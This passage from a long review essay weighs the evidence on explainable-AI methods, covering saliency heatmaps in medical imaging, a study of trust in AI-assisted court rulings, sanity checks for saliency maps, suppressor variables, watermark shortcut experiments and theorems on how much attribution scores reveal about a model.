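Later research on medical images gives little reason to expect more from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews this research and rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant, and because the heatmap came last, some of it may be due to the surgeons' extra time with the task.

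Two other studies among the eight asked people what they thought of explanations. In a survey, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heatmaps high ratings for being understandable and trustworthy. The other study, an experiment, randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which are versions of a picture altered so that the decision changes, reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw LIME or LRP heatmaps.

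These results are compatible with the neurosurgeons' figures. People can like an explanation and feel that they understand it without making better decisions, so a high rating from doctors is weak evidence that a method helps their patients. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar's judgement, from earlier work, that heatmaps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The newer studies of doctors do not refute that judgement.

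### Trust in a court's decision

In the recent research, explanation has its largest effects on trust. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study by researchers in Dublin, who asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third received none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

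| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The added trust was deserved if the explanations made people more willing to accept sound rulings and quicker to challenge bad ones. To measure this, the researchers would have had to vary whether the ruling was right. The results they announced compare only different explanations of an unfavourable ruling, so they cannot show whether participants became better at judging whether a ruling was right.

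It seems that they did not. A general account of how an AI system works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself, even though the general account contains nothing about whether the system handled a particular case correctly. The researchers found that feeling respected explained 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court that explains its rulings may well deserve credit for showing respect, but it can show the same respect when a ruling is wrong.

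The researchers present their findings as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. Fewer appeals are an improvement only if the abandoned appeals would have failed. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that litigants who contest decisions help correct errors, apart from any value contesting has for their dignity. If explanations discourage justified appeals as much as hopeless ones, more of a court's errors will stand. The effect on real litigants may be smaller, since these participants only imagined the ruling, and even those given an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing.

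### Explanation for a purpose and an audience

Defenders of explanation can accept most of this evidence. They argue that a heatmap that doesn't help a busy clinician may still help someone else, and that researchers have rarely said whom their explanations are for. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe a similar idea from philosophy, the pragmatist view that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, because people who ask "why?" want different things in different situations. An engineer looking for a fault in a model needs a detailed explanation that matches the model closely, while a person deciding whether to accept one prediction usually needs a simpler one that leaves more out.

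Cinà and colleagues apply this to hospitals. A program that speeds up scan reconstruction may need no explanation, while one that predicts complications may need one so that doctors can weigh the reasons for the risk. Grote argues similarly in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it threatens a model's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with it.

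Moshkovitz and colleagues agree with the sceptics that explanations rarely influence how people work, but they blame how researchers have approached the subject. Of the 617 conference papers in their review, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve and only 11% included a study with users. More of the papers, 56%, claimed to evaluate faithfulness. These figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the papers and its answers matched the team's own in 88% of a sample of just 25. The review also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies with users are more common.

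Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners found similar gaps in practice. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had difficulty explaining the results to their intended users. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Just over half gave ease of use or good documentation as a reason for choosing a method, and 29.4% gave rigorous research support.

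Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The respondents' purposes also differ from those in the clinical experiments. More than half wanted to debug a model, and more than half wanted to understand patterns in data. A developer with these aims can test a suspicious explanation, but a clinician in the middle of a diagnosis usually cannot.

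Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what an explanation is for and then measure whether it helps the intended people with that task. This is a way of validating explanations, so their view is close to the sceptics'. Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test for one kind of explanation and one audience.

### Knowing what to test

Validation is difficult too, because somebody has to decide what to test. Schuster and Boge object that it is unclear how much evidence from testing, and how varied, is needed to justify trust. Patients differ in age, illness and treatment, and hospitals differ in their scanners and routines. Even 20 such differences with two values each give more than a million combinations, so every validation study covers only a small selection that someone thought important.

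Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture study partly supports the sceptics, but it also illustrates this problem. Their test exposed the shortcut only because they thought to match patients on hospital variables as well as age and sex. A test on new data can reveal that something is wrong without anyone guessing the cause, as when Verma's fake-news classifiers did badly on LIAR. But if two hospitals share the same habits, a model that relies on those habits can pass at both.

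Cinà and colleagues see a role for explanation here. Trials are slow and expensive, often include patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and can be out of date soon after they finish. An explanation might help developers discard a bad model before a trial, or show them which characteristics to balance between the two groups of patients. Carriero and colleagues' kidney model is a reason for caution about the first use, since developers who rejected every model with a strange explanation would have rejected a good one. The second use is safer because a mistaken suspicion would only create some extra work.

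The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk shows what an explanation can contribute. Tests on held-out patients could not expose the error, and a trial in which the model decided whom to send home could have exposed it only by endangering patients with asthma. Reading the model's rules or graphs revealed it without risk to anyone. A sceptic could also have found the problem by noticing that the labels measured survival after treatment. But that would have cast doubt on the predictions for every group that doctors treat differently, whereas the graph for asthma gave the developers one specific group to check.

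## Whether a highlighted region shows what the model learned

The graph for asthma was part of the pneumonia model, so a doctor who read it was reading the model's own calculation. A heatmap comes from a separate procedure and can look right for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A program that traced the animal's outline in every photograph would produce plausible heatmaps for any cow detector, including one that relied on the grass.

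### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether popular methods have this fault. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when its weights do. In one test, the team replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and computed a new heatmap for the same picture at each step. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network. This network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

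Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. It produces crisp, attractive heatmaps, but they hardly changed even when the network had no trained weights left. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the heatmaps are compared. After the team randomized many layers of a network, the outline of a bird was still visible in its heatmap, but the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. When the team ranked pixels by their signed scores, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, though much of the similarity remained if they ignored the signs. The method multiplies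 each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline the photograph remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradients are.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. The structure of convolutional networks partly explains this. In a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units near that pixel are active. Across a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units changes and the gradient changes with it, so the heatmap shows edges even though the network has learned nothing.

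### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may come from the pictures. If a photograph shows one centred object, a trained network should respond mostly to the object, but a random network may do the same because there is little else to respond to. The two heatmaps will then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly.

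To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of each image. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example heatmaps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation does not always ignore the network's weights. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass on their tasks.

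Another problem is that a method producing pure noise would score very well. Two random patterns do not resemble each other, so the method would appear highly sensitive to the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for the similarity measure that such tests often use, and suggest that it helps explain why plain gradients, which are noisy, do so well. They also point out that scrambling only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a correct heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling.

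Binder and colleagues' experiments ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order to Adebayo and colleagues' test. They blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Several members of the team helped invent LRP, but their argument about noise does not depend on these experiments.

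The point about lower layers does not fully excuse Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues went on to scramble every layer, but Yona and Greenfeld's explanation could still excuse it. The test remains useful for catching a method that behaves like an edge detector on every task, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is good. A pass shows that the heatmap depends on the network somehow, but not that the network learned to use the highlighted features as evidence.

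### A feature that says nothing about the label

A correct description of a model can highlight a feature that carries no information about the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very small example. Suppose Y is the quantity to predict and X₂ is a disturbance independent of Y. The only other measurement is

X₁ = Y − X₂

The perfect model is X₁ + X₂, because the disturbance cancels and leaves Y. Both features have a weight of 1, but X₂ alone does not help predict Y. X₂ is a suppressor variable, like the noise-only neuron in the TCAV example.

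Real measurements are rarely this tidy, so Haufe and colleagues also use a noisy version. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature X₁ is Y plus some noise with variance 0.8, and X₂ is only noise, with variance 0.5. The two noises have a correlation of 0.8, as they might if two sensors picked up the same interference. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best possible classifier. It predicts 1 when w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ is positive, with

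w₁ = α, w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂, α = 1/√(1 + (c · s₁/s₂)²)

Here c is the correlation, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises. With these numbers, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the feature that is useless on its own has a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the useful one. Adding it raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% with X₁ alone to about 97%.

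Suppressors probably occur in medicine. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model compares each reading with what is normal for the patient's age. If an explanation lists age as important, a doctor may conclude that old people get the disease more often, or may know that they don't and reject a sound model.

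Haufe and colleagues think a method should give a feature an importance clearly different from zero only if that feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. According to their analysis, gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactual explanations all violate it. Readable linear models also violate it if people take a large weight as a sign that the feature predicts the label. Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also showed that many methods gave suppressors importance, but the paper describes the size of the problem in practice as hard to estimate.

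Deleting X₂ does not reveal the mistake. Without it, the noisy classifier's accuracy falls from 97% to 87%, which seems to confirm that X₂ was important. The usual tests of faithfulness give a method a higher score when deleting its top features lowers the model's accuracy, so highlighting suppressors raises a method's score.

### Right about the model and wrong about the world

One reply is that the model does use X₂. In X₁ + X₂, raising the input X₂ by one raises the output by one, so a method that gave X₂ a score of zero would be wrong about the model. On this view, the score is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a statement about the world.

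In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction between interventional Shapley values, where we set a feature ourselves, and conditional ones, where we only observe it. They argue that neither is better in general and support this with two experiments.

For the first, they trained a model on data from a lending website to predict who would fail to repay a loan. They then changed each applicant's features to the average value, one at a time, starting with those that had the highest scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional scores set the order. For the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores found more of the 40 genes, because the model often used only one gene from a correlated group. An applicant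 who wants a different decision from this lender needs to know which features the model uses, while a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response.

However, conditional scores do not solve the suppressor problem. Suppose that in the example without noise, Y and X₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that in one case both are 1. Then X₁ is 0, and the model's output is 0 + 1 = 1. The interventional Shapley values are 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so the suppressor gets all the credit. The conditional values are 0.5 each. X₂ contributes 0 when it is learned first, because it gives no information about Y on its own, and 1 when it is learned after X₁, because the two together determine Y. Its conditional value is the average of these contributions.

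Haufe and colleagues reply to the defence that people rarely want a fact about the model for its own sake. They want to know whether to trust the model, what to investigate next or what to change in the world. The score can be badly misleading about what to change. If a clerk raises X₂ in the data and leaves X₁ alone, the output rises. But if something raises X₂ in the world, X₁ falls by the same amount, so an applicant or patient who acted on the score by raising X₂ would not change the output.

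Both sides seem right about different questions. The score for X₂ shows that the model "attends to" the entry in one of the senses set out at the start, because the output changes when the entry changes. It does not show that X₂ carries information about the label that the model learned to use, which is what someone looking for a shortcut needs to know.

Haufe and colleagues go too far, though, in treating their property as necessary for all these purposes. In the earlier example of a pattern that additive models miss, the label depends on whether an odd number of features is present, and no single feature is associated with it. A method with the property would have to give every feature a score of zero, even though the features together determine the label. The same problem could arise in the search for combinations of genes that cause a disease, one of the uses of explanation that Haufe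 and colleagues list.

One way to remove suppressors from an explanation is to ask how each feature varies with the model's output across real data, instead of how the output reacts to the feature. This is the Pattern method, which Haufe helped develop. In the noisy example, the covariance of X₂ with the output is

0.70 · 0.51 − 0.71 · 0.50 ≈ 0

where 0.51 is the covariance between the two features and 0.50 is the variance of X₂. The exact value is zero, so the suppressor gets no importance.

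*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a simple linear model of the classifier around one input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with that linear model's output across nearby training examples. In one test, two signals together determined the label, and a third feature contained only the disturbance that affected both. LIME, SHAP and gradients gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also outperformed other methods on artificial images designed to contain suppressors.

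PatternLocal needs enough training data near the input, which someone outside the company that built the model may not have. Its score of zero for X₂ can also mislead. If the sensor that measures X₂ breaks, the classifier will become less accurate, which an engineer who had seen only the PatternLocal scores would not expect.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The suppressor argument shows that a heatmap can highlight an uninformative feature, but not how often this happens with photographs. In *Feature salience*, Benedict Clark, Marta Oliveira and two colleagues, one of them Haufe, tested it with a pale, translucent watermark, similar to the copyright tag in the horse pictures. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

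- Shortcut: the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Noise: it is on half of each.
- Absent: no picture has it.

They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC.

| Trained with the watermark as | Tested: shortcut | Tested: noise | Tested: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Noise | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

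The networks in the first row learned to use the watermark, since they did much worse when it was no longer associated with dogs. Those in the second row learned not to be misled by it. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out in the heatmaps for the first group and much less in those for the second.

Clark and colleagues put the same watermark on every test picture and computed heatmaps with and without it, using five attribution methods. Two were versions of LRP, and one was Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. They measured relative importance, which is the average score of a pixel in the watermarked area divided by the average score of a pixel in the whole picture, ignoring signs. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels get twice the average. These are the results for cats:

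| Method | Shortcut | Noise | Absent in training | Same pictures without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 to 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08 to 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99 to 1.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for networks trained on pictures without it. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, gave the watermark a score of 1.79. A viewer could not have told from one of these heatmaps whether the watermark was a shortcut. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between pictures.

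Whether a picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as noise accounted for at most 3%. The 3% figure understates the difference between the two kinds of network because it includes pictures without a watermark, for which they hardly differ. For watermarked pictures alone, the figure would be roughly 10% to 20%, based on the published averages and standard errors. That is still too little to help someone who has only one network and no matching network that learned the watermark as noise to compare it with.

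### Dark watermarks and bright animals

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were as accurate as the earlier ones. But LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was added, even in networks that used it as a shortcut. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the area.

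For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the baseline explains much of this. Their default baseline is an image of zeros, which is black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one. A pale watermark differs a lot from black and only a little from white. The two heatmaps therefore reflect different comparisons, and both may be accurate. But for a person looking for shortcuts, whether a real one stood out depended on an arbitrary choice about how a file stores brightness.

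In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole pictures. They made one collection from 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this collection scored an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the label. The team then measured how much importance the methods assigned to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation.

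Dark and bright pictures were equally informative in this collection, so a method that tracked information should have treated them alike. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only Deconvolution behaved roughly as it should, giving lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures, and only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

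### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is and are largely independent of the model. The first claim is better supported than the second. When the comparison includes networks trained without watermarks, how a network was trained accounts for 8% to 31% of the variation in importance, so the heatmaps do depend on the network.

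By highlighting the watermark, the heatmaps may also have correctly shown that those networks' output depended on it, even though the networks had never learned anything about it. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, so it did affect their output, as the pasted patch did with Nauta and colleagues' second skin-cancer network. This explanation is harder to apply to the noise networks, because watermarks did not affect their AUC. Those networks may still have used the area to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it, which would make the watermark a suppressor.

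Ignoring signs also matters, because the watermark should consistently count towards "dog" in a network that has learned the shortcut, but might count towards either class in a noise network. Signed heatmaps might have distinguished the two networks, just as signs made the difference for Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test. Clark and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted a general measure of importance, and many published heatmaps also use them.

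They also ran most methods with default settings, and all their networks were of one type, with only three convolutional layers. They defend the defaults by arguing that tuning a method until it highlights the right thing requires already knowing what the right thing is, which is a fair point about practice. But the experiment doesn't show how attribution methods behave on large modern networks or with a carefully chosen baseline.

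The result makes the bright corner in the heatmap weaker evidence than it seemed, though the horse case still stands because it rests on Lapuschkin and colleagues' edited pictures. Once someone has noticed a feature such as the watermark, two simple checks are more informative than the heatmap. Counting how often the watermark appears in each class shows whether it carries information about the label, and adding or removing it shows whether the output depends on it. If both are true, the model is probably using the watermark as evidence. If the output depends on a feature that is equally common in both classes, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may simply be unfamiliar to the network.

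### When importance on the background is harmless

A classifier may be sound even when a heatmap correctly shows that it uses the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. Some collections showed each sign where drivers would usually see it, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, while others used random settings. The team trained three networks on each collection and measured the share of importance that fell on the sign.

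With SHAP, the share was usually a little lower for networks trained on realistic settings. For one network and signs seen from the front, it was 63% with realistic settings and 66% with random ones. Grad-CAM results mostly followed the same pattern, but the order was reversed for that network. Networks trained on realistic settings were also more accurate on realistic test pictures, by a few hundredths of a percentage point. This gain is statistically reliable but small because every network was right more than 99% of the time.

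The shape of the signs made a bigger difference. When the team trained that network only on triangular signs, the share of importance on the sign rose from 58% to 66%. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network that has to distinguish triangles from circles must look at the border between sign and background, so some importance falls outside the sign. This is plausible, but having only 25 kinds of sign to tell apart instead of 82 may also have contributed. In either case, the extra importance on the background came from the task, not from bad training.

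A heatmap that stays on the object does not guarantee a reliable classifier either. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* describes networks trained to ignore everything outside regions that experts had marked as relevant, for example in medical images. This training helped the networks perform better on data that differed from their training data, but the networks whose heatmaps moved furthest towards the marked regions did not reliably improve the most. This may be because some shortcuts have no particular location. If two hospitals' scanners produce images with different contrast, the difference also affects how the diseased tissue looks, so a network that relies on contrast can still have a heatmap that highlights the correct region.

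## What can be concluded from the explanation of one decision

A loan applicant who learns that her low savings counted against her will probably conclude that saving more would help. A doctor who learns that a patient's age lowered the predicted risk may expect the same for other patients of that age. Both draw conclusions about inputs other than the one the program explained. The suppressor examples showed that a correct description of a model can mislead people about the world. Bilodeau et al. and Günther et al. prove that it can also mislead them about the model itself, unless they know the model is fairly simple.

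### One score, several models

Suppose a lender's model uses a single feature x, the applicant's savings in some unit. The applicant has x = 1, and the baseline is x = 0. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at x = 1 minus its output at x = 0. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete method therefore give x the same score.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Output at 1.1 |
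|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + x − x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

The first three models give this applicant the same output, and x gets the same score in each. If she saves a little more, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's doesn't change. The second model's output peaks at x = 0.75 and falls from there on, so if she took the score of 1 as advice to save more, following it would hurt her chances. In the fourth model, x gets a score of zero even though the output near the applicant depends on x.

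These scores are correct, but they compare the applicant with someone who has no savings, and she wants to know how small changes to her current situation would affect the result. The gradient correctly measures those effects here, with slopes of 1, −1, 0 and −1. But it gives no information about the comparison with no savings, and Integrated Gradients was meant to fix that flaw.

### Scores as a test

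Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a statistical test. Someone sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near this input, for example that raising x raises the output or that raising x lowers it. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly deciding "lowers", and specificity is the probability of correctly deciding "raises", each taken for the least favourable model. A person who ignores the scores and flips a coin has 1/2 for both. A person who always answers "lowers" has 1 and 0. Guessing therefore always gives a total of 1, and the theorem shows that scores from a complete and linear method may allow nothing better:

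sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The first two rows of the table contain the proof for one feature. Both models produce a score of 1, so any rule based on the score must answer "lowers" with the same probability q for both. The rule is right with probability q about the second model and 1 − q about the first, and these probabilities add up to 1. Adding more models can only reduce the total, because sensitivity and specificity refer to the worst case.

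Linearity extends the argument to many features. With SHAP or Integrated Gradients, adding a term that depends only on x to the model changes only the score of x, by an amount that completeness determines. One can therefore give x any score by altering the model somewhere between the applicant and the baseline, without changing its behaviour near her. The same construction shows that one cannot tell from the scores whether the output depends on x at all near this input, which someone checking for a shortcut might want to know.

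The construction needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the altered ones. This is easily true of neural networks but not of linear models, for which dividing the score by the distance from the baseline gives the weight. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the first two models in the table get scores of 0.1 and −0.08, and the signs correctly show which way each output is moving.

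A worst-case result does not show how often the scores mislead, which depends on the models one averages over. For models of the form ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, the score and the local slope at x = 1 have opposite signs only about 10% of the time. The rate may be higher or lower for networks trained on real data.

### Running the model again

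As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. A single run at x = 1.1 distinguishes the first three models in the table. This approach applies the interventionists' advice to one decision, and it takes little computation when the question is narrow.

Broad questions take more trials to answer. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether any combination of modest changes would lower her score, and 1% of the combinations would. The probability that n random trials all miss those combinations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. But the share of combinations that lower the score can shrink quickly as features are added. If the score drops only when every feature lies in a particular tenth of its range, the share is one in a thousand with three features and one in ten billion with ten. The number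 of trials needed to keep the chance of missing them below 5% rises from about 3,000 to about 30 billion.

Testing can also show how far from the input an existing explanation holds. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) starts with a local explanation, such as the linear model that LIME fits, and a measure of its quality, such as how well it matches the classifier. The method then queries the classifier to find a box around the input within which the quality stays acceptable. The guarantee is probabilistic, but it gives the user a range of inputs to which the explanation applies, which LIME's weights alone do not.

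### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask a more general question than whether scores answer a particular query. They ask whether an explanation tells its recipient anything about the model's behaviour on other inputs. Let F be the class of all models that the recipient considers possible, f the actual model and x₀ the explained input. Learning the prediction narrows the possibilities to one set, and learning the explanation narrows them to another:

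F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the same explanation is correct at x₀

An explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour that was possible when the recipient knew only the prediction. More precisely, there must be a probability above zero that, on other inputs drawn at random, the models in the second set could give fewer combinations of outputs than those in the first.

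An explanation should at least narrow down what the model could output on other inputs, but a faithful explanation may not do even this. One that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful and rules out nothing. Similarly, the gradient of a decision tree is almost always zero, because the tree's output is constant except where it jumps. A zero gradient at x₀, the input being explained, rules out trees that jump exactly there, but the remaining trees can still produce any outputs on other inputs that the full set could.

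What the recipient already knows makes a large difference. If she knows that the model is a straight line and that its output at x = 1 is 1, the gradient determines the whole line. Now allow tiny wiggles, as in

x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

A function can stay within 0.001 of x everywhere while its slope varies between −9 and 11. Its gradient at one point is then almost no guide to how the output changes over any distance an applicant would care about. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for straight lines but completely uninformative for lines with small wiggles.

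They obtain similar pairs of results for gradients, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 30,000 and no savings", that the person whose decision is being explained satisfies. Most people who satisfy the rule get the same decision, and the share who do is the anchor's precision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
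| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and can change only at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, interventional version | Decision trees of any depth; additive models made from such trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with less than perfect precision | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
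| Anchor with perfect precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a limited slope, if the user also learns the score at the counterfactual |
| Nearest counterfactual | | All of these |

If there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, the gradient at one point can be used to bound the output at nearby points. Suppose an applicant is at x = 1, where the output is 1 and the slope is 1, and the slope changes by at most 4 per unit of x. Then the output at x = 1.1 must lie between 1.08 and 1.12. A limit on the slope itself is not enough, because the slope could still change abruptly close to x = 1.

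The argument for SHAP is less obvious because SHAP runs the model on inputs far from x₀. But the scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the other sampled inputs in a tiny box that contains no inputs sharing a value with x₀, and give each box any output without changing the scores. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. Once the sampled inputs take up all of them, none are left to adjust the scores, so the explanation must rule out some combinations of outputs for those inputs.

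Even for additive models, where SHAP does exactly what its users hope, one score gives surprisingly little information about the model. A feature's score is the height of that feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. If the curve can jump anywhere, knowing its height at one value doesn't help predict its height at the next. A doctor who can see the whole curve, as the doctors in Caruana and colleagues' study could, has much more information than one SHAP score provides.

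Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals also support conclusions about other decisions, because they describe a region. A nearest counterfactual is the closest person to the applicant who gets a different decision, so everyone closer gets the same decision as the applicant. But the programs that produce counterfactuals usually search for a close one without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so users normally can't draw this conclusion.

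Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations of the uninformative kinds is still uninformative for the same rich classes (for anchors, as long as they don't overlap), because a flexible enough model can satisfy each explanation by adjusting a tiny part of its behaviour.

### How much the theorems exclude

These results count an explanation as informative only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. By that standard, a hospital that saw a model's outputs for 10,000 patients would learn nothing about its output for the next one, because for any possible answer, some very deep tree matches all 10,000 outputs and gives that answer for the next patient. Hospitals still learn a good deal from such samples, because they can draw conclusions that are probably right. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work. So far, the theorems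 show that explanations cannot prove anything about a complex model, but not that they provide no evidence.

The positive results are also weaker than they look. Every real tree has a finite depth, so SHAP becomes informative once a bank states that depth, however large. But for a depth of 20, the proof guarantees that the explanation excludes something only when there are more than a million inputs. The definition covers whether an explanation gives any information, not how much. Günther and colleagues also regard measuring the amount as the next problem.

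The theorems also apply to a narrower setting than most uses of explanation: tables of numbers, with features that vary continuously. The argument about SHAP assumes that two people almost never have exactly the same value for a feature, which is false for yes-or-no features such as asthma. In an additive model, the score for asthma is the same for every patient who has it, so explaining the decision for one patient reveals something about the decisions for many others.

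Whether trained models are simpler than the theorems allow is an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. Günther and colleagues plot the decisions of a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees, and its decision changes again a short distance from the counterfactual. For image networks, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) notes that gradients often look scattered and noisy, and traces this at least partly to the network's structure. If that is right, the noise accurately reflects a function whose slope changes quickly, and gradients are uninformative for such functions. Smoothing the heatmap would make it easier to look at but would not simplify the network.

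Developers can instead train networks to change more smoothly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) illustrates this with a network of one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is a list of weights and H is a fixed curve. Its gradient is H′(w · x) · w, so between two inputs x and x′ the gradient changes by at most

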